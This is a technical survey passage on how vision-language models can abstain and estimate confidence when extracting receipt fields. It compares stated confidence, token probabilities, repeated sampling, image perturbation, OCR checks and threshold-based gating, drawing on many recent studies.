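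The expenses program could instead make two calls. The first would send the photograph and ask for the date, total and payment method in prose. The second would send that answer and ask the model to copy it into the schema, with constrained decoding on. The schema would still need a value that means "cannot determine", or the model would have to replace "the date has been torn off" with a date.

In Lee and colleagues' tests, two calls significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and lowered it in only 2. That makes the method safer than built-in reasoning, though it roughly doubles the number of tokens. Reddy and colleagues found a similar benefit from writing a free draft first. For a 1-billion-parameter model on school math problems, the share of answers that were both correct and valid rose from 15.2% to 39.0%.

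The formatting step can still introduce errors. Reddy and colleagues found that, across four models, it preserved a correct draft in 73% to 84% of cases and corrected a wrong one in at most 3.3%, so if the first call invents a date, the second will probably copy it. None of these studies tested whether the second call preserves abstentions. A developer can check this by running torn receipts through both steps and counting how often a date that the prose reports as missing becomes "cannot_determine" in the JSON.

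### Distribution-aware decoding

Ordinary masking checks whether the next token can lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to produce one after that token. Distribution-aware decoding, also called grammar-aligned decoding, aims to correct for this by choosing among complete valid outputs in proportion to the probabilities the model originally gave them. Computing this exactly is impractical, so existing methods approximate it by sampling. They also need more control over generation than an ordinary API call provides.

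This remedy doesn't restore abstentions that the schema blocks. In the sentiment example, it would still give "insufficient_evidence" a probability of 0.10/0.45, or 0.22, because the schema still doesn't allow "I cannot tell".

Distribution-aware decoding could even make abstention rarer. Suppose the only permitted values are "not_stated" and "mixed", and the model gives 0.6 to the token "not" and 0.4 to "mixed". After "not", it gives 0.9 to "enough information" and 0.1 to "_stated". Ordinary masking abstains 60% of the time, because once it picks "not" it has to finish with "_stated". Without masking, "not_stated" had a probability of 0.06 and "mixed" had 0.40, so distribution-aware decoding would abstain only 13% of the time.

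Ordinary masking does better here only because the escape value starts with the same token as the wording the model would use without constraints. Developers could try choosing escape values that match in this way, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether it helps.

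## Confidence stated by the model

An escape value leaves the decision to abstain to the model, while a confidence score lets the expenses program make it. For example, the program can accept a total scored at 90% and send one scored at 60% to a clerk. The easiest score to obtain is stated confidence, which the model writes as part of its answer.

### Asking for a score

The simplest method is to ask for the answer and the score together. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked for JSON with the letter of a multiple-choice answer and a probability from 0 to 100. Another method is to ask for the score in a second call. In their work on confidence targets, Kumaran and colleagues showed each text model a question with its own earlier answer and asked it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each phrase stands for a tenth of the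 probability scale, so code can convert it to a number. A second call costs more, but the request for a score can't affect the answer.

In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs for the probability of each option in a multiple-choice question, without requiring the probabilities to add up to 100%. For the blurred total, the model might give 47.80 a probability of 60% and 41.80 a probability of 35%, so a clerk would know what to check.

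The choice of scale matters, at least on text. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) compared five scales on knowledge, math and common-misconception questions. Scores from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than scores from 0 to 100 in every model, though the gain was small. On a measure where 1 means the scores use all the available information, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95. The 0-to-5 scale did worst, and the 1-to-5 scale that Madhusudhan and colleagues used is just as coarse. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 didn't spread the scores out, because the models still wrote numbers near the top.

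Each field on a receipt needs its own confidence score, placed after the value so that the score can take the value into account. The prompt also has to define the score, because a 95 next to a null date could express high confidence that the date is missing or could just be a number the model often writes. When a score is missing, ConfidenceBench substitutes 25 and Dang and colleagues' tests substitute 50, but the expenses program should send the field to a clerk.

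### A confidence field contains generated text

The model writes a field named "confidence" the same way it writes the shop's name, one token at a time. A value of "95" appears because it is a likely continuation of the text so far, and the API doesn't calculate it from the model's internal probabilities. Constrained decoding can guarantee that the number falls between 0 and 100, but not that it is accurate.

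In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) measured how closely stated confidence is related to token probabilities in Gemma 3 27B, using text-only trivia questions. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's activations just after the answer explained 38%. Altering those activations raised or lowered the score, but altering the activations just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first token, had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates an answer as it produces it, stores the result, and retrieves it when asked for a score.

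The number therefore carries some information, but the evaluation behind it can be biased upward. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two text models with 3 billion parameters. They took wrong answers that had high scores, replaced each with the correct answer, and asked the model for the score again. In some cases the score fell sharply. They traced the inflated scores in those cases to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Adjusting those components cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen2.5-3B on one set of trivia questions from 0.492 to 0.111. A developer can do this with an open-weight model, but not through an ordinary cloud API.

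### Small models and bad photographs

Tian and colleagues (2023) found that, in text models trained on human feedback, stated confidence could be better calibrated than estimates of internal token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that text models were overconfident, with most of their stated scores between 80 and 100.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, July 2026) compared the two kinds of confidence on degraded photographs. Two open-weight VLMs with about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, picked the food shown in each of 100 photographs from four options. Ferdous repeated the test with six kinds of degradation, including blur, glare, low light and heavy compression, each at three levels. Internal confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

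Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition. These scores usually distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, whereas the model's internal confidence usually had an AUROC above 0.9. SmolVLM seldom output a score, and only one of five trial attempts produced a readable number. Its internal confidence distinguished right from wrong answers better than chance, but less reliably than Qwen2-VL's.

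The pattern across conditions is more convincing than the result for any one condition, because some of the most striking figures rest on very few errors. On clean photographs, Qwen2-VL's AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for internal confidence, but the model got only one answer wrong. The 0.92 means only that internal confidence was lower for that answer than for 92% of the right ones. Strong glare gives a better comparison, with 13 errors and AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.91, though the confidence intervals still overlap slightly.

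In severe darkness, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below chance, but its average stated confidence was still 87% and its internal confidence fell by only about 6 points. The AUROC was 0.68 for stated confidence and 0.62 for internal confidence, so the internal signal lost its advantage when errors were most common. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before calling the model. The expenses program would then reject a nearly black photograph before asking for a total.

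*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a similar gap in text models. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations could distinguish right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to useless. The activations of larger VLMs may also contain this information, but Ferdous's results can't show how large the gap is in those models.

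### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

A model can misread a digit, or read every digit correctly and pick the subtotal instead of the total. A single score doesn't distinguish these errors. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained VLMs to describe the image, reason about it, and then give each part a score from 0 to 10. After dividing both scores by 10, they combine them using the harmonic mean:

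combined confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning / (visual + reasoning)

For the blurred total, the model might give 0.3 for its reading of the image and 0.9 for its reasoning. The harmonic mean of these scores is 2 × 0.3 × 0.9 / 1.2, or 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.60. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score, so good reasoning can't fully make up for a bad reading. In training, it gave a calibration error of 0.098, compared with 0.145 for an ordinary average and 0.121 for the lower of the two scores.

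The training rewards right answers and penalizes the squared gap between the combined score and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The visual score was harder to train because there were no labels for whether the image descriptions were correct. Xiao and colleagues therefore estimated visual certainty from two signals. They masked 80% of the image and measured how much the model's token probabilities changed, since a small change suggests that the description came from expectation and not from the picture. They also measured how widely the model spread its probability over alternative words. The target for the visual score rises with the change caused by masking and falls with the spread.

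Training cut Qwen3-VL-4B's ECE from 0.421 to 0.098 and raised its AUROC from 0.524 to 0.763, on average across 13 sets of image questions. Much of that gain would have come from any training on confidence, since the strongest competing method, which used a single score, reached an ECE of 0.167 and an AUROC of 0.694. Adding a second score to that method without training the visual score separately made almost no difference (ECE 0.164, AUROC 0.682).

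That last result should caution developers who can only change the prompt. In a sample that Xiao and colleagues labeled by hand, the untrained model gave high visual scores whether or not it had read the image correctly. A cloud model might do better, but a developer should check its visual scores against known misreadings before using them.

Xiao and colleagues also tested unanswerable questions by removing the images from a set of math problems. The untrained model's average confidence fell only from 0.926 to 0.698, compared with a fall from 0.937 to 0.532 with the single-score method and from 0.834 to 0.218 with VL-Calibration. This is encouraging for the missing date, although a missing image is much easier to notice than a missing strip of paper.

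### Does the score depend on the reasoning before it?

If the model writes "the last digit is unclear" in the evidence field, its confidence should fall. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence responds to what it has written, using Qwen3-VL-4B and the version trained with VL-Calibration. They replaced the model's description of the image, its reasoning or its answer with a different one, left the rest unchanged, and asked for the confidence score again. The table shows how often the replacement barely changed the probabilities of the possible scores, across four sets of math problems.

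| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Yang and colleagues call the scores largely independent of the preceding text, which is fair for the trained model but too strong for the original one, where new reasoning usually changed the score. The score should also fall when an error is introduced, but on a separate collection of paired examples, one error lowered it by an average of only 6 points out of 100 for the original model and 5 for the trained model.

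Confidence fell slightly as Yang and colleagues hid up to 75% of the preceding text, but rose when they hid all of it. They also compared the score just before phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" with the score at the end of the next sentence. In the original model, the two scores differed by no more than 2 points in 78.5% of cases, and neither model's score fell consistently.

Some of this insensitivity may be reasonable. The model still had the image, so it could ignore a false description of it, and a pause to recheck may end with a correct answer. A score that often stays the same when the answer changes is harder to justify, since it is supposed to express confidence in that answer.

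Even so, VL-Calibration raised AUROC from 0.537 to 0.764 on the ten benchmarks Yang and colleagues used. A confidence score can rank answers well by reflecting how hard each question is, without detecting a mistake in a particular answer. The expenses program might therefore get low scores for blurred receipts in general but a high score for a misread 7. If the evidence field mentions a torn edge or an unclear digit and the confidence field contains 95, the code should act on the evidence.

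### Why scores stay near the top

Training that rewards honest confidence scores can still leave most of them high. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per math problem from three text models. Fewer than 5% of the scores were below 0.5, and even the scores for wrong answers clustered near the top of the range.

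Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that a model has tried, so a model that almost never writes a low confidence score rarely gets the chance to learn that one would have earned a better reward. Wang and colleagues prove that the learning signal for each possible score is at most proportional to how often the model writes it. They trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalized miscalibration, but its scores still clustered around a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

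Their remedy is an extra training stage, run first, that teaches the model to use the whole scale. The target score for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result for that answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, the target is 0.7 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. On general reasoning questions unlike the training data, adding this stage brought the scores much closer to the model's actual accuracy (ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182) but only slightly improved their ability to rank right answers above wrong ones (AUROC rose from 0.694 to 0.713).

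### Ranking answers with inflated scores

A threshold can still work with inflated scores if right answers score higher than wrong ones. But a threshold of 0.8 from Chow's rule does not translate to a stated confidence of 80, because inflated scores overstate the chance that an answer is right.

Results on commercial text models suggest that some stated scores rank answers well. In Dai and Wang's tests, AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 across six models, and GPT-5.2 did best. But three values made up 78% to 92% of each model's scores. GPT-5.2 gave a score of exactly 95 to 42.1% of its answers, and 85% of those were right. Out of 1,000 answers, 421 would have that score, and about 63 of them would be wrong. A threshold of 95 would accept all 421, while a threshold of 96 would send them all to the clerk, including about 358 right answers.

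Giving many answers the same top score also limits how far a threshold can reduce errors. Dai and Wang report that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 to 68.4% of its answers and that only 79% of those were right, so even with the strictest threshold, 21% of the accepted answers would be wrong. However, the figures for this model are hard to reconcile. It got 78% of all answers right, which would limit its AUROC to about 0.57 if the answers were pooled, but the paper reports 0.79.

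How well stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones also varies widely between models. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), a text-only study of questions about tables, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only one of five models whose stated scores ranked answers much better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.812. The study advises against using stated confidence to decide when to abstain in high-stakes work.

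The same model's scores can change with the questions. ConfidenceBench tested 15 models on 200 private text questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score, 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models scored worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence.

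The same two models did badly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), 14% of the questions require an image. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives February 2026 figures of 45.9% accuracy and a 50-point calibration error for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 34.4% accuracy and a 46-point error for Claude Opus 4.6. The exam's makers chose questions that earlier models had failed, so the results probably exaggerate how overconfident models are in ordinary use. Newer models have since replaced both, but good calibration on someone else's questions would still be weak evidence of good calibration on receipts.

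ConfidenceBench also included questions the models had no way to answer, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models tended to state 25%, as they should for a guess among four options, and were right more often than that, perhaps because some options were easier to guess. Commercial models can therefore state low confidence when it is obvious that information is missing, but it may not be obvious that a date has been torn off. A developer who chooses a threshold using only complete receipts won't find out whether it catches invented dates, so the labeled sample needs torn receipts too.

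## Confidence measured from probabilities, repeated answers and altered images

The expenses program can calculate a confidence score itself instead of asking the model for one. It can use the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, several answers to the same question, or answers to altered copies of the photograph. Methods that need only text output work through any API. The others need token log probabilities (logprobs), which some providers don't return.

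| Estimator | What it measures | Model calls | Text output alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | How likely the model was to write this answer | 1 | No |
| Token entropy | How widely the model spread its probability at each token | 1 | No |
| P(True) | The probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | 2 | No |
| Self-consistency | The share of repeated answers that agree | Often 5 to 10 | Yes |
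| Semantic entropy | How repeated answers divide into different meanings | Often 10, plus comparisons | Yes, if it counts answers |
| Blank-image test | Whether the answer survives without the image | 2 | Yes |
| Visual semantic entropy | How answers vary across altered copies of the image | One or more per copy | Yes |
| Visual Sensitivity Index | How far blurring shifts the next token's probabilities | 2 | No |
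| Two different readings | Whether a value turns up in both | 2 | Yes |

### Token probabilities

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the program adds up the logprobs:

log p(answer) = log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(tₙ)

Suppose the model writes the blurred total as the tokens "4", "7", "." and "80", with probabilities of 0.98, 0.60, 0.99 and 0.97, whose product is 0.56. Long answers get low products even when every token is fairly certain, so many systems average the logprobs instead. Here the average corresponds to 0.87 per token, which hides the doubtful digit. For a number, the lowest token probability, in this case 0.60, is a better warning.

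Token entropy also takes into account the tokens the model didn't write. At each position it is

H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t),

summed over the possible tokens. If the model gave the second digit a 0.60 chance of being 7 and a 0.40 chance of being 1, the entropy there is 0.67. It would be 0 if the model were certain and 0.69 if it were split evenly between the two.

These scores come with the original call, but they measure how likely the model was to produce the wording, not how likely the answer is to be true. Even when nearly all the probability is on one date, it may be split between "14 March" and "March 14", though a fixed date format mostly solves that. A model with a strong prior for 14 March can also give that date a high probability when it is invented, and neither score would reveal the error.

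Reasoning before the answer can make logprobs harder to interpret. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models on text-only math and exam questions, with reasoning on and off. A formula combined six confidence signals to predict which answers were right. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a high answer logprob counted in favor of an answer with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it counted against the answer in both modes.

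Althoubi's explanation is that the reasoning has already settled the answer, so the logprob shows how firmly the model committed to it. The weight also depends on the other five signals, so the logprob alone may not reverse in the same way. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) argues that reasoning distorts token probabilities in VLMs too.

### P(True)

P(True) is the same self-check as in Chandu and colleagues' confidence-weighted accuracy, with "True" and "False" in place of "yes" and "no". A second call shows the model the question, the image and its own answer, and the program calculates:

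P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

Without logprobs, a program could ask for the verdict many times and count the replies, at a much higher cost.

P(True) has performed poorly on images. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested it on five open-weight VLMs with about 30,000 questions about photographs, medical images, financial charts and college-level problems. Its AUROC averaged 0.56 and never exceeded 0.60, so it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Most of its scores were also close to 0 or 1, which made it badly calibrated. One likely weakness is that the model checks its own answer against the same picture, so if it first read a blurred 7 as a 1, it may well do so again.

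### Repeated answers

Self-consistency requires no probabilities. The program asks the same question several times, with the sampling temperature above zero so that the answers can differ, and calculates the share that match the most common answer. If ten calls return 47.80 six times, 41.80 three times and 17.80 once, the agreement score is 0.6. Kalai and colleagues tested the smallest version of this method, a safeguard in which a model gives two answers and abstains if they are inconsistent.

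Semantic entropy uses the whole distribution of answers. It first groups them by meaning, so that "47.80" and "The total is 47.80" count as the same answer. For free text, a second model usually checks whether each of two answers implies the other. If n of the N answers fall into a group, that group's share is n/N, and the entropy is

SE = −Σ (n/N) ln(n/N),

summed over the groups. For groups of 6, 3 and 1, this gives

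−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give 2.30. Some versions weight each answer by its sequence probability, but this one only counts answers, so it needs only their text.

Entropy can fall even when a rival to the top answer gains votes. If the ten answers split into groups of 6 and 4, 41.80 would gain a vote, but the entropy would fall to 0.67. For a receipt total, the agreement score is easier to interpret, and simple code can group the numbers. Semantic entropy is more useful for free text, such as a description of damaged goods. With either measure, the program should check for abstentions first, because ten replies of "cannot determine" would count as perfect agreement.

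*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculated semantic entropy for Gemini 3.8 Flash from ten text answers per question and tested how well it separated uncertain inputs from clean ones, using photographs and questions from VizWiz. The AUROC was 0.81 for poor photographs, 0.83 for vague or invalid questions, and 0.75 for questions whose uncertainty came from the image and question together, mostly because it was unclear which object the question referred to. These figures are encouraging for developers who can't get logprobs, but they don't measure whether the answers were right.

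Some of this success came from answer length, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.76 on the poor photographs. Gemini 3.8 Flash had declined to answer for half of them. After Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the best score based on repeated answers still reached 0.73, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell to 0.51, about the same as chance. If a model has already written that it can't read the photograph, the program can detect this from that answer without requesting nine more.

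Repeated answers may not be worth generating when logprobs are available. On the poor photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's sequence probability scored 0.84 with one answer, and its semantic entropy scored 0.85 with ten. All the scores were weaker at finding errors. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues altered synthetic scenes and questions, then looked for answers that changed from right to wrong. The median AUROC was 0.69.

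### Errors that a model repeats

Agreement among repeated answers is evidence of accuracy only if wrong answers vary. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using four text models with trivia and science questions. Each model gave its most likely answer and then 15 more with random sampling. The researchers called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the four models and two sets of questions.

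| Estimator | Errors that varied | Errors that repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three on errors that varied and the worst on errors that repeated. Its poor result on repeated errors is almost true by definition, since identical answers have an entropy of zero. Sequence probability and P(True) also did worse on repeated errors, which is more informative because neither depends on repeated sampling. Larger models made fewer errors that varied but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more, so repeated sampling could catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve.

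Reasoning seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would match. Turning on reasoning raised that chance in all ten comparisons, for example from 38% to 51% for the smaller Qwen3 model on a set of math problems. The average share of questions answered wrong more than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. Reasoning therefore left fewer errors to catch, but voting was less likely to expose them.

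A different model can help because it may make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. This is a text-only result, and two models given the same blurred digit could make the same mistake more often.

With images, errors can also repeat because every call starts from the same picture. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph of a bag that a VLM calls a "pouch" in every sample. Sampling varies the choice of words after the model has interpreted the image. If the blur makes a 7 look clearly like a 1, ten calls may all return 41.80, giving an agreement score of 1.

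### Altering the image

Visual semantic entropy alters the image instead of relying on sampling alone. The program makes several slightly different copies of the image, asks the model the same question about each, and groups the answers by meaning. The entropy score rises when the groups are far apart in meaning and no single group dominates. Altered copies of the bag photograph produced answers including "pouch", "bag" and "pocket". For a receipt, the program could try small changes in contrast, angle or cropping.

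Huy and colleagues examined wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL to see why this might work. When the model's internal representation of the image was confident, ordinary sampling gave low entropy despite the error, and altering the image raised the entropy. This analysis left out correct answers, which might also become less stable when the image is altered. However, they report that the full method outperformed earlier ones across five VLMs and five sets of image questions.

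The question's wording should stay the same, because rewording it can change the answer more than altering the image does. Wang and colleagues also tested VL-Uncertainty, which changes both the wording and the image. It mostly did worse than plain semantic entropy calculated with the same sampling method.

A blank-image test checks whether the answer came from the image at all. The program replaces the photograph with a black rectangle of the same size and asks again. If the model still returns 47.80, it didn't read that total from the receipt. The test is less conclusive for common values. A model might answer "card" for a blank image because most people pay by card, but still read "card" correctly when the receipt shows it. Swapping in a different receipt is also useful, because the answer should change to match it.

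An invented value can pass the blank-image test. The model may report no receipt when given a black rectangle, but invent a purchase date of 14 March when given a torn receipt. To test the date, the program would have to cover the part of the image that the model gave as its source and ask again. If the model still returns the date, it didn't need that part of the image. Even if the date disappears, the model may have used a return-by date instead of the purchase date.

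Khanmohammadi and colleagues used blank images to train a confidence score. They trained a small classifier to predict from the VLM's activations, just before the VLM answered, whether the answer would be right. For questions the VLM got right, training also pushed the classifier to give the real image a higher score than a black one. This raised the average AUROC from 0.753 to 0.786. The trained classifier needs only one pass with the real image, but it doesn't work on a model available only through an API because it needs the activations.

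The gain may not extend to every kind of uncertainty. When Wang and colleagues tested this method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it detected poor photographs with an AUROC of 0.90, but scored only 0.54 on questions whose uncertainty came from the image and question together. *VAUQ* (2026) also combines a model's uncertainty with a measure of how much the model used the image, and reports better results than semantic entropy. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, masking important parts of the image, as *VAUQ* does, improved on ordinary entropy by only 0.01 to 0.02.

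### The Visual Insensitivity Gap

In September 2026, Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured how often VLMs give nearly the same output after the relevant part of an image is blurred. Other software finds the object named in the question, and the program blurs that region. It then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after:

VSI = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / p_blur(t))

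This measure, the Visual Sensitivity Index, is zero if blurring changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. When six open-weight VLMs answered questions from three visual perception benchmarks, the index was below 0.05 for between 40% and 97% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark.

Zhang took 83 images with a low index and trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's image encoder to check whether the models had detected the blur. The classifiers told blurred images from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' most likely next token changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang concludes that the encoder picks up visual information that the language part of the model doesn't use.

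That conclusion goes a little too far, because the classifier shows only that the encoder registered the blur, not that the blur removed the evidence needed for the answer. A blurred object may still be recognizable from its outline or surroundings. Many insensitive answers were also right. On a test of whether objects were present, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong in only 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of its answers, compared with none of the most sensitive fifth.

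Wrong answers with a token probability above the model's own median are more worrying. On HallusionBench, which includes charts and visual illusions, they typically made up 25% to 30% of the least sensitive fifth of answers, or about 5% to 6% of all answers. A threshold on token probability would accept many of them, so the index can add useful information.

On its own, the index is an unreliable guide to when a model should abstain. Across 18 pairs of model and benchmark, ordinary token probability was the best signal in ten, a combination of signals that included the index in seven, and the index alone in one. With Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the index reached AUROCs of 0.85 on math questions with images and 0.87 on science questions, but these sets had only 34 and 46 questions. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, its AUROC on the math questions was 0.29, so low sensitivity was more common among right answers than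 wrong ones.

Different models also tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. A second VLM might therefore miss some of the same visual evidence, even if text models seldom repeat each other's errors.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, August 2026) showed that deliberate changes to an image can make a VLM's wrong answers rank above its right ones in confidence without changing any of the answers. A confidence threshold can help with accidental blur, but it doesn't protect against someone trying to get a false claim accepted.

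### Reading a document in two ways

Repeating a prompt often repeats its mistakes, so it can be more useful to give the model a different task. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, June 2026) describes a method that makes two calls for each document. The first, Hunter, fills in every requested field, and because the task is to complete the form, it tends to invent missing values. The second, Mapper, scans the whole page and lists the values it finds, but it tends to overlook those that don't stand out.

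If Hunter returns 14 March for the torn receipt but Mapper lists the shop, the items and the total with no date, the date is suspect. This check needs only text output, but it would miss a blurred total that both calls read as 41.80. It would also wrongly flag a correct date in small print that Mapper missed.

Kumar tested the design with GPT-4o on 267 invoice fields, and the model got about 73% of them right. The full system also used optical character recognition (OCR), separate software that converts printed text in an image into characters and gives each word a confidence score. The first three scores below needed no training, while the others came from classifiers trained on 1,072 labeled fields.

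| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average logprob | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.744 |
| Agreement between Hunter and Mapper, trained | 0.828 |
| Several logprob and entropy statistics, trained | 0.880 |
| OCR signals, trained | 0.896 |
| All signals except Mapper's, trained | 0.911 |
| All signals, trained | 0.928 |

Two different readings did better than five repeated ones, but the comparison favors them because only their score came from a trained classifier. Training also explains much of the apparent advantage over logprobs, since a classifier using only logprob and entropy statistics reached 0.880. Mapper added only 0.017 to a system that already had everything else. The strong OCR signals are more useful to a developer, because OCR software can check a value from any cloud model. If the software can't find 47.80 anywhere on the receipt, that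 is a good reason to send the total to a clerk.

Without retraining, the system reached an AUROC of 0.858 on 828 receipt fields. But the paper's main accuracy figure after filtering is higher than is possible given its share of correct fields, so its other results also need confirmation.

*VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, October 2026) tested a way to score a closed model's output with a separate open-weight VLM. Gemini 3 Flash only had to supply the values, which it read from page images. Qwen3-VL-4B then located each value on the page, and a small classifier estimated whether the value and its location were right. The classifier used Qwen's logprobs and activations, plus an OCR check of the text at that location.

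The system worked well on the kinds of document it was trained on but poorly on some new ones. The table shows the results when it accepted only values with at least 90% confidence.

| Documents | AUROC | Right before filtering | Accepted | Right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar types | 0.940 | 60.0% | 45% | 94.5% |
| New: shareholder notices | 0.611 | 77.2% | 34% | 81.9% |
| New: registration forms | 0.783 | 86.4% | 16% | 97.7% |

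On the shareholder notices, rejecting two-thirds of the values raised accuracy among the rest by only about 5 points. Labeling about 120 fields from a new document type greatly improved the system's confidence scores for locations, but Harikrishnan and colleagues don't report the same gain for values. A developer with a new kind of receipt should therefore test the value scores separately, even if the system highlights the right part of the page. The study had too few invented values to analyze, so it doesn't show whether the system would catch a made-up date on a torn receipt.

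## Refusal enforced by the application

A prompt or an escape value works only if the model acts on it. Application code can instead enforce abstention by replacing an answer with "cannot determine" when its score is below a threshold. This check, or gate, works with any API that returns text, but it can only turn answers into abstentions. It can't recover a total when the model has wrongly abstained, and it still lets through a wrong total with a high score.

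### The gating algorithm

For each receipt, the expenses program would:

1. Validate the output against the schema. If it is cut off or malformed, retry once, then send the receipt to a clerk. Send safety refusals to a person without retrying.
2. Record any field that already holds an escape value as an abstention, along with its reason.
3. Search the page's OCR text for each remaining value and for the evidence the model quoted. Reject the field if either is missing.
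4. Apply simple rules, for example that the date isn't in the future and that the subtotal plus tax equals the total.
5. Calculate a score for each field that passes.
6. Accept the value if its score reaches the threshold for that field.
7. Otherwise, record "cannot_determine", keep the rejected value for the reviewer, and ask for a new photograph or send the field to a clerk.

The third step catches invented values better than misplaced ones. *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, from a team at the Singapore bank OCBC, treats a value with no match on the page as a strong sign of error, and one with several matches as ambiguous. On real invoices, 48% of the values from Qwen3.6-27B were wrong but only 15% were missing from the page, so this search could have caught at most 30% of the errors, and at most 6% on advertising order forms. A return-by date at the foot of a torn receipt would also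 pass, because it appears on the page.

Arithmetic checks can catch some of the remaining errors. If a receipt shows a subtotal of 43.45 and tax of 4.35, a total of 47.80 passes and 41.80 fails. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes an invoice system that raises a field's confidence to near certainty when such checks pass. Raising confidence this way is risky if the model calculated a missing total itself, as models sometimes did on ReceiptBench, because the total will then always match the sum.

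A retry should include new evidence, such as a sharper photograph. Repeating the same question until an answer passes makes it more likely that a wrong answer will pass, as with retries after a refusal.

### Choosing a threshold

The break-even confidence is the right threshold if scores are calibrated, but they rarely are. The developer needs to set the threshold using labeled held-out data, which here means receipts that a person has checked and that were not used to build the score. Some should have the date torn off, so that any date the model invents counts as an error.

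Suppose the developer has 500 labeled totals and wants at most 5% of accepted totals to be wrong. The numbers below are invented.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 180 | 2 | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.80 | 380 | 14 | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| 0.70 | 450 | 27 | 6.0% | 8.2% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the observed error rate is 6/300, or 2%, but the sample may have been lucky. The upper bound is the error rate p at which a sample of 300 would contain 6 or fewer errors only 5% of the time:

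Σ C(300, k) pᵏ (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k from 0 to 6.

The solution is about 3.9%. The observed rates would permit a threshold of 0.80, but the upper bound at that threshold is above 5%, so the developer should choose 0.90.

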